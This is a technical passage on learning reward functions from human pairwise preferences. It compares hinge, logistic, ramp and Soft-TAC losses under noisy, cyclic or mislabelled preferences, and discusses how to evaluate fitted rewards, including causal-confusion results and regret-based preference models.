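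This property helps after training, because if the network gives the cost of an action, the agent can find the cheapest action by convex optimisation. But Amos and colleagues state that training remains non-convex. For example, take the cost v·max(0, ua) of an action a, with u and v both non-negative, and suppose that a person prefers a = 1 to a = 2. The cost is convex in a, but the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − uv), is not convex in u and v together. The loss is 1 at (u, v) = (0, 0), 0 at (1, 1) and 0.75 halfway between them, where a convex loss would be at most 0.5.

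A convex fit can still produce a reward that is hard to maximize. The corridor reward x², for example, has a peak at each wall. If another preference makes one wall better than the other, an agent that improves its position by small steps may end up at the worse one.

*Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* likewise needs convexity in the decision. Its test problem assigns Covid-19 patients from nine counties to 23 hospitals and temporary facilities, some of which may stay closed. For each situation x₀, its network produces a matrix S and a vector q, and the cost of a decision u is

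½uᵀSSᵀu + qᵀu.

The product SSᵀ guarantees that the cost is convex, and existing quadratic solvers can handle it even when the problem includes yes-or-no decisions about opening facilities. The paper does not use input-convex networks because their more general costs would make such problems much harder to solve.

Fitting S is a non-convex problem, even without the network. With a single number s in place of S, a pair can have the loss max(0, 1 − s²), which is 0 at s = 1 and s = −1 but 1 at s = 0. The paper suggests that having many equivalent solutions makes training easier, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The experiment used simulated preferences, based partly on a non-convex formula that no convex quadratic can match everywhere.

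A quadratic cost can be convex in both senses if the program fits H = SSᵀ directly. The cost is linear in H and q, and the matrices H for which uᵀHu is never negative form a convex set. In the one-number example, the loss becomes max(0, 1 − h) with h ≥ 0. To let the cost vary with the situation, a designer can use H = c₁(x₀)H₁ + c₂(x₀)H₂ + …, where the cⱼ are fixed, non-negative functions and each Hⱼ meets the same condition. The vector q can be a similar sum. Both the fit and the choice of action remain convex, but the designer again has to choose the functions cⱼ in advance.

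## Noisy and contradictory preferences

If ten people compare the same two trajectories, six may pick one and four the other. No reward function can satisfy both groups. With unlimited data, the fit minimises the expected loss, which weights each answer by how often people give it.

### One pair with mixed answers

Suppose people prefer the first trajectory with probability p, and z is its return minus the other's. The expected hinge loss is

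p max(0, m − z) + (1 − p) max(0, m + z).

Between z = −m and z = m, the expected loss equals m − (2p − 1)z, which falls as z grows if p is above ½. Above z = m, the first term is zero and the second keeps growing. The minimum is therefore at a gap of z = m for any p between ½ and 1. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2022) gives the same result for binary classification.

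The expected logistic loss is

p log(1 + exp(−z)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(z)).

Its slope is σ(z) − p, where σ is the sigmoid, so the minimum is at σ(z) = p, or z = log(p/(1 − p)).

| Share who prefer the first trajectory | Best gap, hinge | Best gap, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | anything from −m to m | 0 |
| 55% | m | 0.20 |
| 60% | m | 0.41 |
| 90% | m | 2.20 |
| 99% | m | 4.60 |
| 100% | anything from m upwards | no finite minimum |

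With a fixed margin, the hinge loss recovers which trajectory most people prefer, but not how strongly they agree.

### Three trajectories and a tie

When pairs share trajectories, the hinge loss can also lose the direction of a preference. Take three new trajectories, A, B and C. People compare each pair equally often, and the reward function can give each trajectory any return. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 55% of the time and A to C 64.7% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because the odds of the first two preferences, 1.5 and 1.222, multiply to 1.833, which corresponds to a probability of 64.7%.

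Write x for A's return minus B's and y for B's return minus C's, so that the gap between A and C is x + y. As long as all three gaps lie between −m and m, the expected losses add up to

3m − 0.2x − 0.1y − 0.294(x + y).

Raising x or y lowers this total until x + y reaches m. Beyond that point, each further unit raises the loss for A and C by 0.353 and lowers the loss on the other pairs by only 0.2 or 0.1. The minimum is therefore on the line x + y = m. Along that line, moving one unit from y to x lowers the loss for A and B by 0.2 and raises the loss for B and C by 0.1, so the best point is x = m and y = 0, where A's return is m above B's and B and C tie.

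With m = 1, the expected losses are:

| Gaps A–B, B–C, A–C | A and B | B and C | A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 2.56 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2.61 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 2.76 |

This happens because the best gaps for the three pairs cannot all hold at once. Each pair on its own has its lowest loss at a gap of m, but the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so it would be 2m if they were both m. The fit misses the best gap for the pair on which people agree least. More data would not help, since the fit already uses the exact preference probabilities, and changing m would only rescale the returns.

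The tie lowers accuracy only slightly here, from 59.9% of answers predicted with the correct order to 58.2% when guessing between B and C. Ties also disappear when preferences are clearer. If people preferred A to B and B to C 65% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model would put A over C at 77.5%. Widening the gap between B and C past the tie would then reduce the loss by 0.3 per unit and add only 0.225, so the best gaps would be m between A and B, m between B and C, and 2m between A and C.

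Uematsu and Lee (2017), in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, study how to score positively labelled items above negatively labelled ones. They work out all the cases for three items and then generalise them. If a unique scoring function minimises the hinge loss on a discrete set of items, the scores of neighbouring items in the ranking differ by either 0 or exactly the margin.

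### Why convexity does not prevent the tie

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, prove that the pairwise hinge loss is inconsistent in the same setting. Each item has some probability of a positive label. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly drawn positive item outscores a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half. A loss is consistent if, for any label probabilities, every sequence of scoring functions whose expected loss approaches the minimum also approaches the best possible AUC.

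The three trajectories fit this setting almost exactly. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 of getting a positive label. When two trajectories get different labels, the positive one is A rather than B 60% of the time, B rather than C 55% of the time, and A rather than C 64.7% of the time. The three pairs get different labels nearly equally often. These probabilities also satisfy the conditions of Gao and Zhou's counterexample, in which the hinge loss ties the two lower items.

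The hinge loss is convex and slopes downwards at z = 0, so the score difference that minimizes the expected loss for any single pair has the right sign. That would be enough for consistency in ordinary classification, where the best score for each input can be chosen independently. In ranking, however, each score affects many pairs. Convexity guarantees that a search can find the lowest total loss, but the scores that achieve it can still produce the wrong ranking.

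Gao and Zhou show that a convex, non-increasing loss is consistent if it is also differentiable everywhere and slopes downwards at zero. Such a loss would not tie B and C. If they were tied, both would have the same gap to A, but B beats A 40% of the time and C only 35.3%, and B also beats C more often than not. The loss could not have zero slope with respect to both returns, so raising B or lowering C would reduce it. The hinge loss can tie them because its slope can take a range of values at its corner, which allows the two returns to balance.

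Rounding the corner, or squaring the hinge to get max(0, m − z)², therefore restores the order:

| Loss (m = 1) | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hinge, corner rounded from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Squared hinge | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

A sharper corner gives a smaller gap between B and C, which a limited data set may not reveal. The squared hinge gives more useful gaps, but its penalty for a badly misordered pair grows with the square of the shortfall. Uematsu and Lee also consider smooth losses that keep falling as z grows. They prove that the best gaps for separate pairs always add up only for a family of these losses that includes the logistic and exponential losses. With other losses of this kind, the fitted gaps are a compromise between pairs, though the order is still correct.

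### Margins over many alternatives

Maximum margin planning compares a demonstrated path with every alternative at once, and its loss also has a consistency problem. Suppose 40% of teachers choose one path and 30% choose each of two others, with a margin of 1 for every wrong path. If all three scores start equal, raising the first path's score by a small amount a lowers the loss by a in 40% of cases and raises it by a in the other 60%. The best fit therefore gives all three paths the same score, even though the first is the most popular.

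Nowak-Vila and colleagues study when such max-margin losses are consistent. Here L(y, y′) is the cost of predicting y′ when the right output is y, and it also serves as the margin. The loss is consistent if the highest-scoring output always has the lowest expected cost. With only two outputs it is, as in the single-pair result. With more than two, they prove the following:

- Consistency requires L to be a distance with a special structure. For any three outputs there must be an output z, possibly one of the three, that lies on a shortest route between each two of them. A cost of 1 for every wrong output fails this test, and so does the squared difference between grades.
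- Consistency holds if L measures distance along the branches of a tree. The absolute difference between ordered grades is an example, with the grades as points on a single branch.
- For any other distance, consistency still holds if one output always has a probability of at least ½.

The last result suggests that maximum margin planning is safest when most teachers would choose the same path. Nowak-Vila and colleagues also propose restricting which alternatives enter the maximum. This makes the loss consistent for more choices of L, including the one that assigns 1 to every wrong output.

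### Clean labels, margins that add up and soft labels

The tie among A, B and C depends on people disagreeing. If everyone preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, then gaps of m, m and 2m would give zero loss, because a gap larger than the margin adds no loss when nobody gives the opposite answer. Gao and Zhou prove that, without label noise, the ranking error exceeds its minimum by no more than the hinge loss exceeds its own minimum. Their result applies to preferences generated by a fixed rule, such as the automaton in the work of Alinejad and colleagues.

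When the labels contain no errors, the logistic loss has no finite minimizer unless something limits the reward. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show this for a common kind of training data, in which an error-free judge picks the best of several language model answers and developers pair that answer with another from the same set.

A designer can also clean the labels by asking about each pair many times and keeping the majority answer. For the 55% preference between B and C, it takes about 270 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

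Another solution is to use margins that add up, such as the true gaps of 0.405 for A and B, 0.201 for B and C, and 0.606 for A and C, with the same margin for both possible answers to each comparison. Each pair's loss is then lowest when the difference in returns equals its margin, and because 0.405 + 0.201 = 0.606, one set of returns achieves all three minima. Margins of 2, 1 and 3 would also give the right order.

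Gap-dependent margins can do more harm than a fixed margin when they don't add up. If the margins are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C, the best-fitting reward gaps are 2, −0.5 and 1.5, which puts C above B even though most people prefer B. The margins could be inconsistent in this way if the people who rated A against C used the rating scale more cautiously than the others.

Soft labels record the degree of agreement directly. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a label q between 0 and 1 estimates the share of people who prefer the first answer, and the hinge loss becomes

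q max(0, m − z) + (1 − q) max(0, m + z).

This loss is linear in q, so it is still convex in the parameters of a linear reward. It is also the expected hinge loss from the start of this section, with q in place of p. Liu and colleagues prove that soft labels that are correct on average give the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels. Soft labels therefore do not break the tie, but they vary less, which helps when data is limited.

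In the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference probabilities, and a 1-billion-parameter language model learned from labels of varying precision. The table shows the language model's accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from the training data.

| Labels | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Three levels | 76.2% | 80.2% |
| Five levels | 76.6% | 81.0% |
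| Exact probability | 78.0% | 81.9% |

With more precise labels, the logistic loss gained 5.2 percentage points and the hinge loss only 2.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hinge may have done worse because they tried only four margins and because only some of the pairs affect a hinge fit. A third possible reason is that a fixed margin gives a 60% label and a 90% label the same best gap.

A soft label can also set the margin. Liu and colleagues recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. If the model holds and the labels are accurate, the margins for A over B and B over C sum to the margin for A over C.

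### When the Bradley–Terry model fails

The logistic loss recovers the right gaps for A, B and C because their probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the expected logistic loss is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the true ones. Each pair is weighted by how often people compare it. If the reward can match all the probabilities, the divergence is zero and these frequencies don't matter. Otherwise, the fit trades off errors between pairs, so the choice of comparisons affects the result.

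Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 55% of the time, but B to C 95% of the time. A majority prefers A in both of its comparisons, but with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the logistic loss gives B a reward 0.44 higher than A's. If people compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the logistic loss gives A a reward 0.12 higher than B's. With equal numbers of comparisons, the hinge loss gives A and B the same reward and puts C below them by the margin m.

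When the reward can give each trajectory any return and people compare all pairs equally often, the logistic loss ranks trajectories by the average share of comparisons they win, known as the Borda count. Suppose a small majority prefers trajectory A to B, but B beats a third trajectory, C, so decisively that B wins 70% on average and A only 55%. The logistic loss then ranks B above A. Whether B should come first depends on whether a large majority should count for more than a small one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the logistic loss can contradict majority preferences in this way even with equal numbers of comparisons.

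A reward with limited features can contradict a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a theorem on this for linear rewards and a wide class of convex losses, including the hinge and logistic losses. In an example for the hinge loss with m = 1, four trajectories have feature totals D = (2, 1), E = (1, 1), F = (0, 0) and G = (−0.04, 0.06). The true weights are (1, 1) for 60% of people and (−1, 0) for the other 40%. The two groups disagree about every pair among D, E and F, but everyone prefers G to F.

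People compare D with E twice as often as they compare E with F, D with F, or G with F. The weights with the lowest expected loss are (1, −1), which give F a return of 0 and G a return of −0.1. Because F and G have nearly the same features, reversing their order takes a large change in the weights, and that change would increase the loss on the disputed pairs by more than it would reduce the loss on G and F.

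A reward function richer than a linear one can still contradict unanimous preferences when fitted with the logistic loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited parameters. They also show that, under further assumptions, a linear reward agrees with unanimous preferences if the feature differences in the data have equal lengths and point evenly in all directions, though it can still contradict majority preferences.

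### Cycles

Preferences form a cycle if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The three return gaps always add up to zero, so at least one preference must fail. For a cycle of k pairs,

Σ max(0, m − zᵢ) ≥ Σ (m − zᵢ) = km.

This bound holds for every reward function, including a neural network. If someone gives opposite answers about the same pair on two days, those answers form a cycle of two and contribute at least 2m to the loss. The bounds for cycles that share no comparisons add up, so with ten separate cycles of three, the total loss is at least 30m. Contradictions left out of this count can raise the minimum loss further.

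For a single cycle of k preferences, the hinge loss equals km whenever no gap between returns exceeds the margin m. Any order of A, B and C, or a three-way tie, can therefore have the lowest loss, and a small penalty on the returns would select the tie. The logistic loss is lowest only at the tie. The results are more definite when the majorities differ in size. Suppose that people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 65% and C to A 55%. Both losses then rank A first, despite the narrow majority for C over A, but the logistic loss ranks B above C, while the hinge loss ties them.

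### Wrong labels and capped losses

Some labels are mistakes. If a label swaps τ⁺ and τ⁻ in a pair whose correct reward gap is g, the pair's hinge loss is m + g, which grows without limit as g increases. Each update is proportional to the feature difference, so one mistake about two very different trajectories can outweigh many correct labels.

Take a reward with a single weight θ, m = 1, nine correct pairs with a feature difference of 1 and one mislabelled pair with a feature difference of −10. The total loss is

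9 max(0, 1 − θ) + max(0, 1 + 10θ).

Between θ = −0.1 and θ = 1, the nine correct pairs contribute a slope of −9 to the loss and the mistaken pair contributes +10. The minimum is therefore at θ = −0.1, which fits the mistaken pair but ranks all nine correct pairs wrongly. Giving the mistaken pair a weight of 0.1 would move the minimum to θ = 1 and keep the loss convex, but the designer would have to decide in advance that long feature differences should count for less.

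Another remedy is to cap the loss of each pair, which limits the damage from any one mistake. With a cap of 2, the total loss is 2 at θ = 1 and 9.9 at θ = −0.1. However, a capped hinge loss isn't convex. With a cap K, the loss is 0 at z = m and K at z = m − 2K, so convexity would require a loss of at most K/2 at the midpoint, z = m − K, but the loss there is K.

In the ten-pair example, the capped loss is 10 at θ = 0, rises to 10.1 at θ = 0.1 and then falls to 2 at θ = 1. So training that starts at θ = 0 and takes small steps moves left and settles at θ = −0.1, the same wrong answer as before.

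A cap of 2m, which gives the "ramp" loss, has a further advantage. For every z, the losses at z and −z then add up to 2m, and a loss with a constant sum of this kind is called symmetric. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss for a pair becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + 2mε.

Suppose each preference label is flipped with the same probability ε, where ε is below ½. If the loss is symmetric, meaning that its values for a label and for the flipped label add up to a constant, the flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best reward function stays the same. The ordinary hinge loss with margin m is symmetric only when the reward gap between the two trajectories is between −m and m.

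The ramp loss also breaks the tie among A, B and C. Each pair's expected loss is now lowest at any gap of m or more, so gaps of m, m and 2m minimise all three expected losses at once. The size of a gap still doesn't measure how strongly people agree.

A convex loss can be symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, only if its graph is a straight line. Symmetry makes ℓ(−z) a constant minus a convex function, so ℓ is concave as well as convex. The straight-line loss m − z is called the "unhinged" loss. It decreases without limit as the gap grows, so it needs a penalty on the weights. Minimizing it would also give the wrong sign in the ten-pair example.

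*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) tested these losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher true reward. With 30% or 40% of labels flipped, the ramp and sigmoid losses gave notably higher accuracy than the hinge and logistic losses. Models trained with the ramp loss picked the larger digit 92.2% of the time with no flipped labels, 82.2% with 30% flipped and 70.8% with 40%. The test flipped labels at random, but people's mistakes may follow a pattern, such as always preferring the faster trip, and symmetric losses don't protect against mistakes of that kind.

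## Testing the fitted reward

The easiest test of a fitted reward is to check whether it orders new pairs of trajectories correctly. The test that takes the most work is to train an agent on the reward and judge its behavior. A reward can order new pairs almost perfectly and still produce a useless agent, even if the fit reached the lowest possible loss.

### Accuracy on new trajectories

Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs with z > 0 among comparisons not used in the fit. Rescaling a reward changes its hinge loss but not its accuracy, so accuracy is a fair way to compare fits with different margins or losses. But the highest achievable accuracy may be well below 100%. If people split 60–40 on every pair, no reward can predict more than 60% of new answers on average. Having a second person judge some of the pairs gives a rough idea of this limit, since two people agree only 52% of the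 time when the split is 60–40.

The way the designer divides the data also matters. If a random tenth of the pairs is held out, the same trajectories appear in both the training and test sets. When the training data contain B over A and A over C, every reward that fits them also ranks B over C, so testing on that pair reveals nothing. If the data consist of all 52,326 pairs that 324 trajectories can form, labelled without errors, such chains determine the order of more than 99% of the held-out pairs. A lookup table with one return per trajectory would then score almost perfectly, although it contains nothing about states and actions and could only guess about a new trajectory. A large neural network can memorise trajectories in much the same way.

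The remedy is to split the trajectories first and form pairs only within each group. Holding out a fifth of the trajectories leaves 64% of the pairs for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% combine a training trajectory with a test one and must be discarded. Segments from the same trajectory belong in the same group. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* followed this approach, with 1,770 test pairs from 60 separate trajectories. Each trajectory appears in 59 of those pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and uncertainty should be estimated by resampling trajectories instead of pairs.

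### Return gaps and rival rewards

Accuracy counts a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 10, so it helps to plot the held-out gaps against the margin. If most training pairs meet the margin but the held-out gaps cluster around zero, the reward has probably overfitted to the training pairs. A few very negative gaps suggest wrong labels or a missing feature. With a fixed margin, the plot cannot show how strong people's preferences are.

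The designer can also check whether rewards that fit the data equally well agree on new trajectories. For a neural reward, the designer can train from several random starts and compare the rankings. For a linear reward, two linear programs give an exact answer. Given a new pair with feature difference Δ′, they find the smallest and largest values of θᵀΔ′ among all weights with zero hinge loss. If both values have the same sign, the comparisons determine which trajectory ranks higher. With m = 1, every zero-loss reward for the delivery robot scores a trajectory at least 1 higher for having one fewer collision at equal progress. But these rewards disagree about whether eight more units of progress are worth one more collision, as the different step sizes showed earlier.

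Even if all the rewards agree, they may be wrong, because they come from the same data and may reflect the same coincidence in it.

### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

The study of causal confusion shows how badly such coincidences can mislead an agent. It used simulated tasks, including a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target, a robot that feeds a person and a robot that scratches an itch. The trajectories came from an expert agent that took random actions at rates from 0 to 100%, and the true reward supplied the labels. A small neural network learned a reward from these labels with a logistic loss, and a new agent then trained on that reward for a million steps. With 52,326 comparisons, the results were:

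| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of agent trained on fitted reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of agent trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Fitted return of the first agent | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Fitted return of the second agent | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the reward is at fault. In all three tasks, the fitted reward gives the worse agent a higher return, so training the agent better would not help. In a simulated running task, the problem was instead the agent's training. The fitted reward gave 816 to the agent trained on the true reward and only 191 to the agent trained on the fitted reward, so the second agent had failed to find behaviour that scored higher under the reward it was trained on.

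In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to minimise the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head received a higher reward than feeding them. In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the agent learned to fold its arm and spin.

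A convex fit can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a linear reward has two features, the signed distance d and the absolute distance |d|, and d is never negative in the data. The features are then identical on the data, so only the sum of their weights affects the hinge loss. A small penalty on the weights splits the total equally, which gives a reward proportional to −(d + |d|)/2. This equals −d in front of the mouth and 0 behind it, so the robot gets the same reward for holding the spoon behind the head as for bringing it to the mouth. The fit is already at the unique global minimum, and neither a better solver nor a larger margin would correct the mistake.

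More data helped in some tasks. Going from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching never exceeded 1.3%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent. The scratching agent improved with an extra input that indicated directly whether the robot had scratched the itch.

Validation accuracy was a poor predictor of which reward would work best. When labels were noisy, some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5%. A larger network came closer to the true reward on the training data but was further from it on the states that the trained agent visited. To find such errors, which test pairs from the original trajectories cannot reveal, the designer can collect new comparisons that include the trained agent's own behaviour and then refit the reward with them.

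### Asking people for their reasons

A person who says why one trajectory is better can rule out some coincidences directly. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A neural network converts each trajectory into a vector, and a frozen language model does the same for the reason. The method splits each trajectory's vector into a part along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it, then trains the reward to fit the preference using the first part alone. The stricter of two versions also adds a squared penalty on any difference between the scores that the two trajectories get from the second part.

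The tests used simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour. In the picking task, a reward trained without reasons was right on 98.0% of pairs with the original colours, but on only 54.0% when the colours were swapped. Training on a second task with the opposite colours raised accuracy with swapped colours to 60.0%, and adding reasons raised it to 82.0%. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, it was 78.3%.

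The benefit did not appear in every test. In an experiment with four tasks, the stricter version scored 86.0% on the pulling task with swapped colours, while a reward trained without reasons scored 90.7%. A program generated all the labels and reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the true cause. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect.

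Their network is not convex in its parameters, but fitting a linear reward stays convex when we add reasons. Suppose the person prefers the delivery robot's trip A to trip C "because it made more progress". We can then require progress alone to meet the margin, which adds the linear constraint 2θ₁ ≥ 1. With a small penalty, the weights become (1/2, −3/2), so this one reason determines the sign of the progress weight.

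### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues use a measure of agreement called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) both to check rewards and to train them. Let P be the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and Q the number that they order in opposite ways. Let X be the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's judgement. Then

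TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

Kendall's tau-b ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it is twice the accuracy minus 1. For the delivery robot, the weights (1, −1) tie A with B and order the other two pairs correctly, so the coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. Like accuracy, it covers only the trajectories that people compared.

In a user study, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights by hand for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. All saw the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group that saw the TAC and 20% of the time for the other. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

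The coefficient changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth version called Soft-TAC. This is the tanh loss from the earlier racing example:

L(θ) = 1 − average of tanh(αz),

where α sets the steepness. As α grows, each pair's loss approaches 0 if the order is right and 2 if it is wrong. Soft-TAC is symmetric, like the ramp loss. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, random label flips do not change the best reward. The flip rate may vary between pairs, provided that it stays below ½ and that some available reward orders every true preference correctly. But in that limit the loss is just the staircase count of misordered pairs, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

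On 148 human comparisons from Lunar Lander, a linear reward fitted with Soft-TAC led to landings on the pad 70% of the time, versus 50% with cross-entropy, another name for the logistic loss. The difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.29), and the game's own reward gave 100%. Neural rewards for two other tasks also fell well short of the true reward:

| Reward used for training | Reacher, final return | Hopper, final return |
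|---|---|---|
| Fitted with cross-entropy | −30.6 | 991 |
| Fitted with Soft-TAC | −23.3 | 1,011 |
| True reward | −3.5 | 2,540 |

Soft-TAC closed about a quarter of the gap between cross-entropy and the true reward in Reacher and almost none of it in Hopper.

The differences were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Agents trained with Soft-TAC drove faster laps, as described earlier, and failed to complete a lap with an average of 1.2 of the 552 cars, compared with 11.0 for agents trained with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy agents were also slower than agents trained on the default reward, whose best laps averaged 276.0 seconds.

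Muslimani and colleagues then used 118 comparisons to teach aggressive and timid driving by fitting the weights on overtaking and collisions. For timid driving, Soft-TAC gave a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.8 for cross-entropy. For aggressive driving, it gave overtaking a weight of 2.7, compared with 1.4. Pair accuracy alone would not have revealed how the aggressive agents differed. The Soft-TAC agents left the track significantly more often than the cross-entropy agents, but did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in better positions.

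### Do people prefer the higher total?

Every fit so far has assumed that people prefer the trajectory with more total reward. Knox and colleagues call this the partial-return model, because a segment's total leaves out whatever happens before and after it. They propose instead that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions, which they call its regret. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return available from state s. When actions have predictable results and γ = 1,

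regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the segment + V*(end)].

When outcomes involve chance, they use the expected result of each action, so that a good decision with bad luck still has no regret.

The partial-return and regret models rank two clips of a car near a wall differently. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100, and the first car starts safely but can no longer avoid crashing by the end of the clip. Its total reward is 0 and its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could do no better than a scrape, so its total reward is −1 and its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The partial-return model therefore ranks the first clip higher, while the regret model ranks the second higher, as most people probably would.

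To compare the models on human data, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game where a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who seemed not to understand the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average logistic loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often when there was little. The regret model's advantage may be smaller elsewhere, since the evidence comes from one game in which people had learned the true reward beforehand.

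Under the regret model, the hinge loss is no longer convex in general, even with a linear reward. The best return from a state, V*(s), is the maximum over policies of returns that are linear in θ, so it is convex in θ. The difference between two regrets adds some of these values and subtracts others, and subtracting a convex function can destroy convexity. Comparing complete episodes that begin in the same state avoids this problem when transitions are deterministic. The values at the start then cancel and those at the end are zero, so both models make the same predictions.

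### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

When people judge by regret, the usual fit can still be useful, but its scores then approximate the optimal advantage instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage is the expected return from taking it and then acting optimally, minus V*(s). It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A segment's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so a model that sums a score over the steps learns to approximate the advantage, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The same argument applies to a linear hinge fit, which remains convex if the scores are linear in the parameters.

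An agent can use this function directly by choosing the action with the highest score in each state. Most methods instead treat it as a reward and train an agent to maximise its sum. If the function is the exact advantage, the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, because the best action in every state scores 0 and no policy can achieve a positive total.

Errors in the fitted function can change this. In the earlier grid world, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so going back and forth once adds up to −2. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot rule out a fit that adds a constant to every step. If that constant is 1.5, going back and forth adds up to +1, and an agent that maximises the total will do so forever. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action still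 walks to the goal, because the constant doesn't change which action is best.

Knox and colleagues tested the effect of such loops in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two ways of using the fitted function performed differently in 75 runs, and Knox and colleagues had correctly predicted the better one in 73 of these. They based each prediction on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy should end the episode. Padding finished episodes with extra steps whose score is fixed at zero helps determine the constant. This padding moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, but often still left an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending the episode.

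### Training people to fit the model

A designer can try to influence how people make their comparisons instead of changing the preference model to suit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this without trying to change what people wanted. They showed participants each segment's total reward or regret, trained them to judge by one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question.

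Showing people the quantities and training them both produced close agreement with either model. Showing the quantities is mainly a proof of concept, since calculating them requires the reward that the designer is trying to learn. Changing the question is much easier, but it had significant effects only for some models and settings. For a convex fit, training people to judge by total reward is attractive because it would make the partial-return assumption more accurate without changing the loss. However, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants to apply their training to a new task, the participants no longer followed one of the models, possibly because the process was too tiring.
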